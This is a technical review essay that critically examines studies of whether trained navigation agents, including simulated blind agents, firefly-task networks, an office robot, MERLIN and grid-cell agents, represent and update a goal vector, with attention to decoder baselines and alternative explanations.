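The current observation doesn't include past positions, so this looks like good evidence of memory. It isn't evidence of path integration, though, because the network received each position as an input at the time and only had to keep a trace of it.

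The comparison also favors the agent's memory, because a memory from the wrong episode contains nothing about the current one, including the agent's current position. A decoder given only that position and the number of steps taken would probably have an error well below 3.2 m. For example, if an agent is 10 m from its start after 150 steps, it was probably somewhere in between 100 steps ago. A fair comparison would measure how much the memory improves on that decoder's estimate.

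The same concern affects their finding that the agent forgets detours. The decoders made larger errors for positions on a detour, and Wijmans and colleagues infer that the memory keeps only what is useful for reaching the goal. But a decoder that based its estimates partly on the current position would make the same errors, because a detour is by definition somewhere the agent would not be expected to go. In the transplant experiment, the second agent avoids the detours, which fits selective forgetting, but it could also avoid them if it remembered them as dead ends.

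The evidence for maps has a better baseline. Wijmans and colleagues used a decoder to predict which parts of the floor near the agent's path were walkable. The overlap between predicted and true maps, as a share of their combined area, was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained ones. When an agent had walked along one wall of a corridor, the decoder often correctly predicted a parallel wall on the other side. The researchers point out that this prediction also depends on what the decoder has learnt about the layout of buildings.

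They then repeated the test on an agent with a depth camera and got mixed results. The overlap score was slightly higher for the untrained network (42.9%) than for the trained one (40.1%), but the trained network had a higher average accuracy for free and blocked areas (61.8% compared with 53.1%). They conjecture that agents build maps only when the task leaves them no easier solution, and that a camera provides one.

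Besides the camera, the two agents differed in the goal and position inputs they received. The sighted agent was the one from 2019, which receives the goal vector at every step but not its own position relative to the start. To put walls in the right place on a map, its network would first have to compute the agent's position from changes in the goal vector. The blind agent receives its position directly. The mixed result could therefore come from the camera, the different goal input, or both. Training a sighted agent with g, p and θ as separate inputs would help to decide between these explanations.

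The wheeled robot receives the goal and its own position separately, but it also has a camera. Its researchers decoded accurate maps of the 3 × 3 m area around the robot from its memory. However, its depth sensors measure the distance to nearby obstacles at every step, so the network may largely be passing on its current sensor readings. This would fit with the decoded maps being least accurate in areas the sensors can't cover.

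### Setting position and heading to zero

Unlike these experiments, one in an appendix takes away information that the blind agent needs for its goal vector. Wijmans and colleagues repeated the transplant, but set the second agent's position and heading readings to zero for the whole episode. The agent often succeeded on routes of up to about 5 m, and they conclude that the memory is enough to navigate short distances without any external information.

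This is the closest their study comes to a removal test. A held goal vector would be of little use here, so the second agent would have to track its own movement, probably by counting its actions. It still receives its previous action, and every action has its usual effect unless the agent hits something. After a collision, the count would be wrong, and without position readings the agent could not detect the collision in the usual way. That could explain why it managed only short routes. Collisions also ruined the dead reckoning that Datta and colleagues tried, even with exact movement.

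The main reason to be cautious about this result is that Wijmans and colleagues trained the second agent with the readings set to zero. They had little choice, because zeros in these inputs mean that the agent is at its starting point and facing its original direction. An agent that relied on them would calculate a goal vector of (4, 3) in the example wherever it went. Because of this training, the result shows what this kind of network can learn, but not whether the original agent could already update a goal vector.

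The second agent had trouble learning to turn around for the return trip, so Wijmans and colleagues also rewarded it for turning towards the shortest path to the goal. The agent didn't receive this reward during testing, but in training the reward encouraged it to keep track of its heading in a way that ordinary navigation training might not.

It is also unclear which inputs the agent still had. Wijmans and colleagues write that it navigated from its memory and its previous action alone. But in their list of changes to the experiment, they mention setting only the GPS-and-compass inputs to zero. They don't list the goal coordinates or the stopping cue, which are separate inputs.

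Whether the agent still received the goal coordinates matters only on the outward trip. If it did, it had to remember its initial heading and track its movement, but it didn't have to remember the goal. On the return trip, the goal is S, the origin of the coordinate system that the two agents share, so its coordinates should be (0, 0) in every episode, whether or not the experimenters set them to zero. The agent therefore has to work out the way back from its memory.

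The stopping cue matters more. If the simulator calculated it from the zeroed position, it would have stayed constant throughout the episode and given the agent no information. If the simulator used the true position, the agent could have used the cue to detect when it had arrived, making the return trip possible without a goal vector. The agent usually finishes the outward trip facing away from S, so it could turn around, walk forward, and stop when the cue dropped below 0.2. Wijmans and colleagues note that turning around and walking forward is enough to make progress on the return trip, and that this trip was easier than the outward one.

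The outward trip is harder to explain this way, because the first agent's final heading gives little information about which direction to leave S in. Even with the goal coordinates and a working cue, the second agent would need to know how far it had turned to set off in the right direction. The result is reasonable evidence that the network can learn to update at least the bearing of the goal over a few metres. The evidence would be stronger if the results also showed how well the agent did with an empty memory, but they cover only the agent with the trained memory.

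The 2025 robot study includes a related test, which predicts the robot's position over the next 20 steps (about 6 seconds) without new observations. A linear decoder applied to the current memory was off by 0.77 m on average. Running the robot's own recurrent network forward reduced the error to 0.56 m. The robot can travel up to 6 m in that time, so the prediction must include a good deal of movement. But the prediction depends on guessing the robot's future actions as well as their effects, and some of the predicted movement may come from the decoders themselves. The network also has an output trained to predict the current goal vector. Running the network forward through a known series of actions and checking that output at each step would be much closer to a full removal test.

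## Agents shown the goal once that must keep track of it

In the firefly task, a target appears on the ground for 0.3 seconds, and the agent must then steer to that spot from memory. Neuroscientists designed the task for macaques, which cross a virtual plain with a joystick. Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki (2024) trained neural networks on it in *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*. They mainly wanted to compare network designs, but their experiments also amount to removal and altered-movement tests on networks that have no goal input for most of every trial.

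The target is 1 to 4 m away and up to 35° to either side of straight ahead. The agent moves at up to 2 m/s, so even the furthest target takes about two seconds to reach. It succeeds if it stops within 0.65 m of the target's centre. The plain has no obstacles. It also has no lasting landmarks, because the small triangles that make up its texture each disappear after about a quarter of a second. A monkey can use the triangles to judge how fast it is moving, but not to work out where it is.

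The networks receive numbers instead of images. Every 0.1 seconds they get the forward speed, the turning speed, the last joystick command and, while the target is visible in the first 0.3 seconds, its two coordinates. Zhang and colleagues define these coordinates relative to the start of the trial, so even then the network receives the fixed goal coordinates rather than the goal vector. After that, the coordinates are zero, and the network has only its last command and the two speed readings, which contain random errors with standard deviations of 0.2 m/s and 9°/s.

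This is condition 3 with the goal withheld after the first few steps. The network receives the zeros in every training trial, so they are familiar input. It also has no position reading to use instead, whereas the drone in Conrad and colleagues' study could have used its distances from the edges of the flight area.

### A held goal and a clock

Every network design learnt the task from reward alone, with no extra objective for predicting its position or the goal. Relaying the target's coordinates or holding the last goal vector would not have been enough to solve it.

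However, a network could succeed without updating anything by converting the target's location into a timed series of commands, such as a short turn followed by 1.5 seconds at full speed, and carrying them out regardless of what happens. The simulator adds random errors to the agent's actual speed at each step, with standard deviations of 0.4 m/s and 18°/s. But on a straight two-second drive to a target 4 m away, these errors add up to a standard deviation of just under 20 cm along the path and about a third of a metre to the side. An agent following a fixed plan would usually still stop within 0.65 m of the target, so good scores on ordinary trials don't rule out that the agent is storing the original goal and timing its movements.

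### Higher speeds and pushes

Zhang and colleagues then froze the networks' weights and changed the gain, the speed that a given joystick command produces. At 1.5 or 2 times the normal gain, an agent that follows a fixed plan or counts its own commands travels too far, but the speed readings reflect the new gain.

For comparison, the researchers took each agent's commands from ordinary trials and replayed them at the new gains, which made the agents overshoot. When the agents chose their own commands, they adapted to varying degrees. The best design had errors comparable to those of monkeys facing the same gains.

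In a second test, the simulator pushed the agent off course for one second, at a random time and with random strength. The strongest pushes peaked at 2 m/s and 120°/s. Over the full second, such a push moves the agent about 1 m and turns it by nearly 60°. The agent's speed readings include the push, but its commands do not. The better designs again had errors comparable to the monkeys' and much smaller than the other designs'.

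These tests show that neither a fixed memory of the goal, with or without a clock, nor counting commands alone explains the better agents' performance. The agents must have used the sensed speeds to adjust whatever they were steering by.

The researchers saved each network's weights every 500 trials and, for each test, used the set that earned the highest reward rate under that test's conditions. So although the networks had never trained with the new gains, the researchers had selected weights that performed well under those gains. The results still show that ordinary training can produce a network that updates from sensed motion, though a typical network might do it less well.

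### How much weight the sensed speed gets

The designs differed most in how they learnt. Each agent had an actor, which chose the commands, and a critic, which evaluated them during training by estimating the reward still to come. In the best-performing design, which Zhang and colleagues call modular, the actor and critic each consisted of a recurrent network followed by layers without memory, and the critic received the command it was evaluating only in those later layers. The holistic design used a single recurrent network for everything.

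The researchers compared the trained agents with reference agents that used a hand-built Kalman filter in place of the recurrent network. At each step, the filter predicts the agent's speed from its last command and then corrects the prediction with the speed reading. In this task, the weight on the reading depends only on the two sources of error:

w = σₐ² / (σₐ² + σₒ²)

where σₐ is the standard deviation of the error in the prediction and σₒ that of the error in the reading. With the usual training values of 0.4 m/s and 0.2 m/s, w is 0.8, so the estimated speed is 20% prediction and 80% reading. If the two errors are swapped, w is 0.2.

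This weight explains why some agents cope with a new gain and others don't. Suppose the gain doubles, the target is 3 m straight ahead, and the agent drives at full speed until it estimates that it has travelled 3 m. The values in the table are calculated, not measured, and leave out random errors.

| Weight on the speed reading | Estimated speed (true speed 4 m/s) | Distance travelled before stopping |
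|---|---|---|
| 0 (commands only) | 2 m/s | 6 m |
| 0.2 | 2.4 m/s | 5 m |
| 0.8 | 3.6 m/s | 3.3 m |
| 1 (readings only) | 4 m/s | 3 m |

An agent with a weight of 0.8 still lands well inside the success zone, while one with 0.2 misses by 2 m.

Zhang and colleagues trained each design under 16 combinations of errors. To estimate how much the trained networks relied on each source, they increased the error in one source at a time and compared the loss of accuracy with that of the reference agents. The modular agents came to rely on whichever source had been more reliable in training, and the more an agent relied on its readings, the better it coped with both higher gains and pushes. Holistic agents often relied on their commands even when the readings were more accurate. With ten times as much training, they learnt to weight the two sources correctly, but they still did worse than the modular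 agents on the new tests.

This filter corrects only the estimated speed. After the target vanishes, no input contains the agent's position or the goal, so any error in the estimated position remains. The network can make this error grow more slowly by weighting its two sources well, but it can't remove the error.

### Decoding position from the firefly agents

Zhang and colleagues also trained linear decoders on the actor's recurrent units during the gain and push tests. These decoders predicted the agent's position relative to the start, not the goal vector. Their errors were small at the normal gain, but at higher gains they were larger in the agents that navigated badly.

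Decoding position is better evidence of path integration here than it was in the blind agents, which received their position at every step. But on an undisturbed trial, a decoder could estimate position from the target's location and the elapsed time. The researchers fitted new decoders for each gain, so this shortcut could also work at double speed. Random pushes make the shortcut much less useful, because the target's location and the elapsed time don't determine how far a push has moved the agent.

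On pushed trials, the decoded stopping points fell short of the true ones in the direction of the push, and harder pushes produced larger errors. For forward and backward pushes, the correlation between the push and this error ranged from −0.30 to −0.69 across four designs, and agents with modular critics were less affected. Even the better networks seem to have registered only part of the push. Some of the effect may come from the decoders, because regression pulls predictions towards the average.

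Even a perfect position estimate would not include the goal. To steer, the actor needs the target as well, and the recurrent network could store the combination in at least three ways:

- the target's fixed coordinates g, the agent's position p and its heading θ, all separately;
- the difference g − p, measured along the axes of the start, plus the heading;
- the goal vector itself, in the agent's own frame.

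The hand-built filter uses the second format. Its position estimate starts at minus the target's coordinates, so it always holds the displacement between the agent and the target, and the layers after it must do the rotation. The modular agents' accuracy falls in a similar way to the filter's as the errors increase, but this doesn't show that they store the same quantities.

If position can be decoded, the agent is less likely to be using the third format alone. To recover p from the goal vector, a decoder would need g and would have to rotate the vector back, which a linear decoder can't do exactly. But it might come close, because the trials are short and the agent seldom turns far.

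Decoding g − p would not distinguish the first two formats, because a linear decoder can do the subtraction. Recovering the goal's distance ahead and to the side, in metres, throughout a pushed trial would be much more informative, because a linear decoder could not compute these from a stored target and a stored position alone.

The modular actor's later layers have no memory, so after 0.3 seconds all their information about the target comes from the recurrent network. The right command depends on g, p and θ only through the goal vector, so an actor that steers correctly after a push must compute at least a rough equivalent of that vector. It may do so in the recurrent network or only in the later layers, and the decoded positions are consistent with both.

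### A robot with two position estimates

The firefly agents cross an empty plain for a couple of seconds. *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* studies a robot that finds its way through an office, and covers 262 runs in the real building. The robot's design comes from *Learning to navigate efficiently and precisely in real environments*, by Bono, Poirier and colleagues. Its network chooses one of 28 combinations of forward and turning speed three times a second, while the robot keeps moving.

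The network receives the following inputs.

| Input | Source on the robot | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal coordinates | The task | Never, but the network receives them at every step |
| First position and heading estimate | Wheel encoders, whose readings ordinary code adds up | Every step |
| Second position and heading estimate | A laser scanner, matched to an existing map | Every 1 to 2 seconds |
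| Current speed | Included with both position estimates in the 2025 study | With each estimate |
| Camera image and distances to obstacles | One colour camera and four depth cameras | Every step |
| Previous action | The network | Every step |

This is closest to condition 2, with noise. Like the blind agents, the network doesn't have to remember the goal or integrate its path, but it must compute the goal vector, and to do that well it must combine two unreliable estimates.

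Bono and colleagues simulate the errors in both estimates. The wheel estimate drifts because each step adds an average error of 1 cm plus random variation. The second estimate doesn't drift, but it arrives only once every 8 to 12 steps and is much noisier. If the values they list are variances in metres, its standard deviation is about 17 cm in each direction. An agent that relied on a single such reading would then stop within 0.2 m of the goal only about half the time, while the wheel estimate's error would keep growing on long routes.

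The trained agent nonetheless stopped within 0.2 m of the goal in 97.4% of 2,500 simulated episodes. It probably does this by combining readings over several steps, which requires memory. Removing the second estimate also cut success from 100% to 70% in a simulated version of the office.

The researchers also trained the network to output the current goal vector from its hidden state. The layer that chooses actions doesn't receive this prediction, but because the output is linear, training pushes the recurrent network to do the rotation.

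To test whether the robot needed that training, Bono and colleagues compared four versions on the same 20 routes, both in simulation and in the real office.

| Goal input | Position estimates | Trained to output the goal vector | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current goal vector | None | No | 40% | 35% |
| Fixed coordinates | Both | No | 70% | 50% |
| Fixed coordinates | Both | Yes | 100% | 40% |
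| Fixed coordinates | Wheels only | Yes | 70% | 25% |

The version that received the goal vector did worst in simulation, the reverse of what happens with a perfect sensor. Ordinary code calculated this vector from a noisy external position estimate, and the network had no wheel readings to smooth it with. The comparison therefore shows that a noisy supplied vector can be worse than the readings needed to compute a better one, but not that a network computes the vector better than ordinary code would from the same readings.

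The second version is the most interesting to decode because it succeeded in 14 of 20 simulated episodes, although nothing in its training explicitly required a goal vector. Decoding the goal's position from its hidden state, as metres ahead and metres to the side, would test whether navigation training alone produces a goal vector. On the real robot, the second version succeeded in ten runs and the version with the extra training in eight, a difference too small to mean much. Bono and colleagues suspect that the extra training taught the network to handle simulated odometry errors that differ from the real ones.

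After longer training and other changes, the robot in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* reached 92.5% success in the real office. A real run counted as a success if the robot stopped within 1 m of the goal, so the robot could have succeeded with a fairly inaccurate goal vector. In simulation, where the limit was 0.2 m, the agent succeeded in 97.6% of episodes.

### Forecasting without new observations

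To keep a goal vector up to date, a network must work out how its own movement changes its position. To look for this ability, the researchers recorded 500,000 simulated episodes and trained models to forecast the robot's next 20 positions and headings from a single hidden state. The forecasts were open-loop, meaning that no new observations could correct them.

A third model did better than both the linear decoder and the version that ran the agent's recurrent network forward. Its average position error was 0.44 m, and it nearly halved the linear decoder's heading error. But besides the hidden state, it received the fixed goal coordinates and the robot's action just before the predicted moment, which for a forecast 20 steps ahead is an action 19 steps in the future. The goal coordinates also help predict which way the robot will go. Some of the improvement therefore comes from information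 about the future route that this model received directly.

The version that ran the network forward seems a better test of what the agent has learnt, but it too had help. In simplified form, it calculates each new hidden state as

h′ = σ(Wh + ψ(h))

where h is the previous hidden state, W contains the agent's own recurrent weights, and σ is the function that limits the activity. The last term, ψ, is a three-layer network that the researchers trained to make up for the missing observations. With 1,024 units per layer, it is large enough to learn a good deal about the robot's motion by itself. It could even cancel out Wh and put its own prediction in its place. Repeating the test with the recurrent weights of an untrained agent would show how much W contributes. The researchers themselves call the results of this version "lukewarm".

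The linear decoder had no such help, but its forecasts also need a baseline. The network receives the robot's current position and speed, so the hidden state may simply pass them along. Assuming that the robot keeps its current speed and rate of turn gives a reasonable forecast for the first second or two, and the linear forecasts were also good at first and became inaccurate later. A decoder trained only on the current inputs would show how much the hidden state adds.

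All three models forecast the robot's own motion, not its goal vector. An experimenter could combine a forecast position with the fixed goal coordinates to get a future goal vector, but the experimenter would then be doing the subtraction and rotation. The forecasts are evidence that the network has learnt something about how the robot moves, which is only part of what is needed to update a goal vector.

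### Prediction and correction in the robot

The researchers' claim that the robot's network works like a Kalman filter is based on the tests in which they disturbed either the odometry or the robot's dynamics, such as its damping.

To compare disturbances such as a 10% change in damping and odometry noise on a common scale, they replayed 1,000 five-second action sequences with and without each disturbance and averaged the distance between the two paths. They regard an average of up to 0.5 m as realistic and more than 1 m as severe.

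By this measure, odometry noise harmed the agent trained with realistic motion more than any other disturbance did, and changes in response time and damping harmed it almost as much. The researchers conclude that the agent relies on a learnt model of its motion as well as on its sensors.

The network's sensitivity to both false odometry and changed dynamics fits a Kalman filter, but it is weak evidence that the network combines prediction with correction, because a simpler agent could show the same sensitivity. An agent that calculated the goal vector afresh from each odometry reading, without predicting anything, would still go to the wrong place when the readings were false. Changed dynamics would hurt it too, since a robot that takes longer to brake can overshoot the goal even when its estimate of the goal vector is perfect.

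The researchers also retrained the agent under varied dynamics, with a description of the current dynamics as an extra input. This recovered 11 to 31 percentage points of success when response time varied, 11 to 28 for damping and 1 to 11 for maximum speed, depending on the severity of the disturbance. Much of the original loss therefore came from unfamiliarity with the changed dynamics. But the description helps the agent choose when to brake as well as estimate where it is, so we can't tell from the recovery which of these had gone wrong.

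The firefly experiments are stronger evidence for prediction and correction, because Zhang and colleagues varied the reliability of each source during training and found that the weighting changed to match. The same could be done with the robot by training copies with different amounts of noise in the second position estimate. If the wheel estimate has drifted by half a metre when a new laser-based reading arrives, the predicted goal vector should shift by most of that distance in a copy trained with accurate readings, and by much less in a copy trained with noisy ones.

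Another experiment in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* replaced one kind of input at a time with values from other scenes to calculate how much each contributed to success. Wheel odometry and the distances to obstacles contributed most. The camera image, the second position estimate and the previous action contributed much less. The low score for the previous action suggests that the network doesn't depend heavily on counting its commands, although its hidden state may contain traces of the last command even without that input. The network's strongest source of information about its position is wheel odometry, which ordinary code integrates before the network receives it.

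## Agents that are never given the displacement to the goal

The firefly agents see their target's coordinates for 0.3 seconds. Other agents never receive the displacement to the goal, so any goal vector in their hidden state cannot be a copy of a supplied one. If a decoder can predict the goal vector from the hidden state, the network has probably computed it, unless the agent can see the goal or the decoder has done the calculation itself.

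Three of the best-known examples were published in 2018. *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (Wayne, Hung and colleagues) trained an agent called MERLIN to find an object in mazes it had not seen before. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues) trained agents to cross London, Paris and New York using images from Google Street View. *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues) studied an agent whose units resemble navigation cells in the mammalian brain.

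Two studies from 2025 also look for spatial information in the hidden states of agents without a goal sensor. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, by Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, studies an agent that forages for food and water, and Jin and Jia study a recurrent maze agent.

| Study | Goal information the agent receives | What the researchers looked for | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
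| Wayne and colleagues | None, until the goal comes into view | The goal's position in the maze, and its distance and direction from the agent | The image encoder alone, and two other agents | Position off by 1.67 units on average, and both quantities clearer than in the comparisons |
| Mirowski and colleagues | A fixed code for the goal's place in the city | The goal's direction from the agent | Random guessing (90° error) | About 60° error |
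| Banino and colleagues | A stored code for the goal's place | The goal's distance and direction | The same agent with its grid units silenced | Decodable, but less accurately after silencing |
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues | None, beyond what is in view | The agent's own past and future positions | The agent's average displacement | Better than chance relative to the start, at chance relative to the agent's body |
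| Jin and Jia | None | Correlations between hidden states and pictures of whole paths | A partly random network | Above 0.8 for the first ten pairs of variables |

### Goals that come into view

MERLIN receives the current camera image, its own velocity, and its last action and reward. Each episode takes place in a new maze with the goal object in one of the rooms. After reaching the object, the agent reappears in a random room and has to find its way back, as often as it can in 90 seconds. The largest mazes measure 15 × 15 units and have up to seven rooms.

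The jumps mean that the agent can't rely on path integration alone. After each jump, any goal vector the agent has been updating is wrong, and it can't work out where it has landed by adding up its velocity readings. It has to recognise its new location from what it sees and combine this with a memory of where the goal was.

Wayne and colleagues trained two kinds of decoder. One predicted the goal's absolute position in the maze. The other predicted the goal's position relative to the agent, as one of 16 directions and one of 22 distances, which is a coarse version of the goal vector. They trained both kinds on the agent's memory and, as a control, on the image encoder's output alone.

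Decoding the goal vector from the image encoder's output is an important control because the goal is a visible object. When the goal is in view, its place in the image gives its direction, and its apparent size gives a rough distance. A network could relay both from the current frame, much as a standard point-goal agent relays its sensor reading. The encoder has no memory, so this control estimates how much of the goal vector the current frame supplies. If decoding from the agent's memory works better, the improvement probably comes from earlier observations.

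Decoding from the memory was more accurate. It gave the goal's absolute position with an average error of 1.67 units, summed over the two axes, whereas always guessing the middle of the maze would give an error of about 7.5 units if goals were evenly spread. The error fell as the agent made more trips to the goal, as it should if the agent was learning the maze. Wayne and colleagues report the errors for the image encoder and for the goal vector only as graphs, but they describe the goal vector as much easier to decode from MERLIN's memory than from any image encoder or from the two comparison agents.

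This is good evidence that MERLIN remembers where the goal is, but weaker evidence that it computes a goal vector. According to the methods section, the decoders have a hidden layer of 256 units, so they could do much of the subtraction and rotation themselves. The caption to the goal-vector graph instead mentions logistic regression, which could do less of this computation. An untrained copy of the memory would be a useful baseline.

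The averages also mix steps when the goal was in view with steps when it was hidden. Reporting the hidden steps separately would show how well the agent does when it has to rely on memory. Near the goal, the visible object clearly affects the network. Wayne and colleagues measured how much each pixel influenced MERLIN's prediction of future reward 20, 10 and 5 steps before the reward arrived, and the goal object stood out from the rest of the image.

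MERLIN's reward prediction also rose while the goal was still out of sight. The rise requires memory, but it could come from an estimate of how soon the agent will arrive, without any information about direction.

### Codes for the goal's place

Mirowski and colleagues' agents receive an image, their last action and reward, and a description of the goal based on 644 landmarks. The value for landmark i is

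gᵢ = exp(−0.002 dᵢ) / Σₖ exp(−0.002 dₖ)

where dᵢ is the distance from the goal to that landmark. If there were only two landmarks, 500 m and 1,000 m from the goal, the description would be (0.73, 0.27). It stays the same until the agent comes within 100 m of the goal and receives a new one. It is therefore a form of fixed goal coordinates, and agents that received latitude and longitude instead did about as well. To work out the goal vector, the agent would have to recognise its own position and heading from the images. It can learn to do this because it trains and navigates in the same city.

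The main design has two recurrent networks. The first receives the images and the goal description and passes 64 numbers to the second, which chooses the actions. Mirowski and colleagues hoped that the first network would turn the fixed description into directions relative to the agent. To check, they trained a decoder to predict the goal's direction relative to the agent from the first network's 256 hidden units. Its average error was about 60°, compared with 90° for random guesses.

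Random guessing is a weak baseline here because a competent agent often faces roughly towards its goal as it travels. A decoder that always answered "straight ahead" could therefore also average less than 90° of error. If the goal's direction were spread evenly over the 240° in front of the agent, that answer would be off by 60° on average. The decoder also had a hidden layer, and the researchers had trained the first network to predict the agent's heading. Even with this help, the result was poor for a supposed goal vector.

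Mirowski and colleagues' transfer experiment gives some indirect support for a shared code for directions. They trained agents on four parts of Manhattan, froze the image encoder and the second network, and trained only a new first network for a fifth part. The agent did about as well there as one trained on all five parts. The second network could therefore use signals from a first network trained on an area that was new to the second. These signals might represent the goal's direction, but they could equally represent the next turn, which often differs from the goal's direction on a street grid. Decoding both from the 64 numbers would help to tell them apart.

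During training, Banino and colleagues' agent developed units similar to grid cells, which are neurons that become active at many places arranged in a roughly hexagonal pattern. Because each unit responds at many places, a combination of active units represents a location. The agent uses one combination for its own location and a stored one for the goal's location.

A network that has place codes for the agent and the goal must still compute the displacement between them. Suppose the code for a position along a corridor consists of its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. An agent at 7 m has the code (1, 3), and a goal at 10 m has the code (1, 2), so the difference is (0, −1). To get the displacement of 3 m, the network has to find a number that is a multiple of 3 and 1 less than a multiple of 4, and exclude other solutions such as −9 m.

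In *Using Grid Cells for Navigation*, Bush, Barry and colleagues (2015) treat finding the vector to the goal as a computational problem in its own right, particularly when the vector is much longer than the largest spacing between a grid cell's active places, and propose several neural networks that could solve it. *Navigating with grid and place cells in cluttered environments* uses a hand-built mechanism to calculate the vector between the agent's location and its destination, each represented by a separate set of grid cells. The mechanism outputs a direction in the environment's frame, so converting it to the agent's own frame would still require a rotation.

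Banino and colleagues report that they could decode the straight-line distance and direction to the goal from their agent's network. Since the agent receives place codes instead of this vector, the result is better evidence that the agent computes the vector than it would be in condition 1. As with MERLIN, the strength of that evidence also depends on the type of decoder.

DeepMind also reports that silencing the grid units made the agent navigate worse and made the decoded distance and direction less accurate. We would expect both effects if the network computed the vector from the grid code and steered by it, but also if silencing the units only made the agent lose track of its location, because any decoder that needed that location would then do worse.

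A more specific test is to replace the stored code with the code for another place. If the agent then goes to that place, the stored code determines its destination. If the decoded vector also changes to match the new place, the network is recomputing the vector from the code.

### Decoding positions and paths instead

Simmons-Edler and colleagues' foraging agent lives on a grid of 96 × 96 squares and sees the 9 × 11 squares around it. It has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators, and it often returns directly to food it found earlier. The researchers used linear decoders to predict the agent's own past and future positions. They did not decode the vector to a remembered food patch, though it would be useful for these returns.

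Decoders could predict these positions up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future when they were measured from the starting point, but not at all when they were measured relative to the agent's body. The decoders weren't asked to predict the position of a food patch, so the second result is not evidence that the agent has no goal vector.

The first result depends on an extra training objective, which taught the network to output its current position relative to the start. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed this objective and left only rewards for survival, a linear decoder recovered position no better than chance. Yet these agents moved around in much the same way, and they performed worse only in large arenas. They may have stored their position in a form that a linear decoder can't recover, or they may have managed without it.

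Jin and Jia's results bear more directly on the goal vector. They plotted their maze agent's hidden states along the main axes of variation and coloured the points by direction or distance to the goal. The points often formed a ring, with similar directions next to each other. Points from positions nearer the goal sometimes lay closer to one edge of the ring. Jin and Jia take this as a sign that the network represents direction and distance.

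A simpler explanation is that the network tracked only its progress along the route. These states were collected while the agent repeated a near-optimal route, returning to the start each time it reached the goal. A network that repeats the same series of states will trace a closed loop whatever the states represent. On an efficient route, the distance to the goal also shrinks with almost every step, so tracking progress alone could produce the same colours.

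A decoder trained in a single maze would not show whether the agent represents the vector to the goal or only its own position. The agent moves up, down, left or right and has no heading, so no rotation is needed. Because the goal stays in one place, the vector is a constant minus the agent's position, and a linear decoder that can recover the position can also recover the vector. Testing the decoder in mazes with different goal locations would distinguish the two.

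Jin and Jia's main numerical result concerns whole paths. They turned each path into a 21 × 21 picture and used canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted sums of the hidden units that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the pixels. The first ten pairs of sums all had correlations above 0.8, whereas in a partly random network only the first few correlations were high. This links the hidden state to the shape and direction of a path. But the direction of a path can differ a lot from the bearing of the goal from the agent's current position when a wall is in the way.

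### Reaching the goal without a goal vector

The simplest alternative is to search for the goal. In MERLIN's largest mazes, the two comparison agents reached the goal 11 times per episode on average, while MERLIN averaged 24 and professional game testers 19. The goal was much harder to decode from the comparison agents' networks than from MERLIN's, and the agents didn't return to it any faster on later visits, so they may have searched for it again each time. Counting successes alone would have shown that the comparison agents were worse, but not that they lacked a useful memory of the goal.

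An agent can also store a route. When Jin and Jia inserted hidden states from the best run through a maze into their agent, it usually settled on a successful route in about 50 steps instead of about 250. Randomising the dimensions most closely related to the path brought the time back to about 250 steps. Those dimensions therefore account for the benefit of the inserted state, but a remembered series of turns could provide the same benefit.

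Another of their experiments also suggests that the network learnt routes. They cut it off from the maze and repeatedly fed it a fixed series of views from a good run. Starting from different hidden states, the network could settle back into the cycle of activity it had shown in the maze. A network might behave this way if it had learnt which action follows each view on a familiar path.

An agent that navigates by landmarks needs to know only how to reach the next one. MERLIN retrieves stored memories in three parallel streams, and Wayne and colleagues checked where the agent had formed each memory. One stream mostly retrieved memories from places just ahead of the agent, and another from around the goal. The third often retrieved memories of doorways on the way, particularly near the goal's room. The same division appeared across five trained agents. MERLIN could therefore head for a remembered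 doorway and then for the goal once the goal came into view, although the goal's position can also be decoded from its memory.

With a place-based code, an agent can also memorise what to do at each place for each goal, as the blind agents trained in a single building did. Mirowski and colleagues' city agents could do the same. The researchers tested them on unfamiliar goals by excluding a quarter of the possible destinations from training, though the agents could still pass through those areas. The agents then missed 11% of goals in excluded squares about 250 m wide, 20% in 500 m squares and 38% in 1 km squares.

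The agents covered half the distance to the excluded goals in a similar number of steps for all three sizes, so they usually set off in a sensible direction. Mirowski and colleagues conclude that the agents had an approximate representation of these goals that stopped being useful near the end. That representation could be a rough goal vector, but the description of an excluded goal also resembles those of its trained neighbours, so an agent could instead follow what it had learnt for a neighbouring goal and then get lost in the last few streets. The goal description does matter, since an agent trained without it ran in widening circles.

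An agent's use of new shortcuts is harder to explain by memorised actions or routes. Nautilus' *Artificial Neural Nets Grow Brainlike Navigation Cells* reports that Banino and colleagues' agent preferred a previously closed door when it offered a shorter way to the goal. An agent that only replayed a stored route would have kept to the longer way. Banino takes this preference as evidence of vector-based navigation, but an agent that remembered how the rooms connect could also choose the door by noticing that it joined two familiar places.

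The same agent may use more than one method. *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* reports that trained agents, like people, switch between vector-based strategies and transition-based ones, which rely on knowing which place leads to which. Decoding the goal vector from all of an agent's steps together could therefore give a mediocre average that describes neither strategy. It would be better to decode it separately on journeys where the two strategies require different first moves, and to check whether the vector is clearer when the agent makes the move that fits the vector-based strategy.
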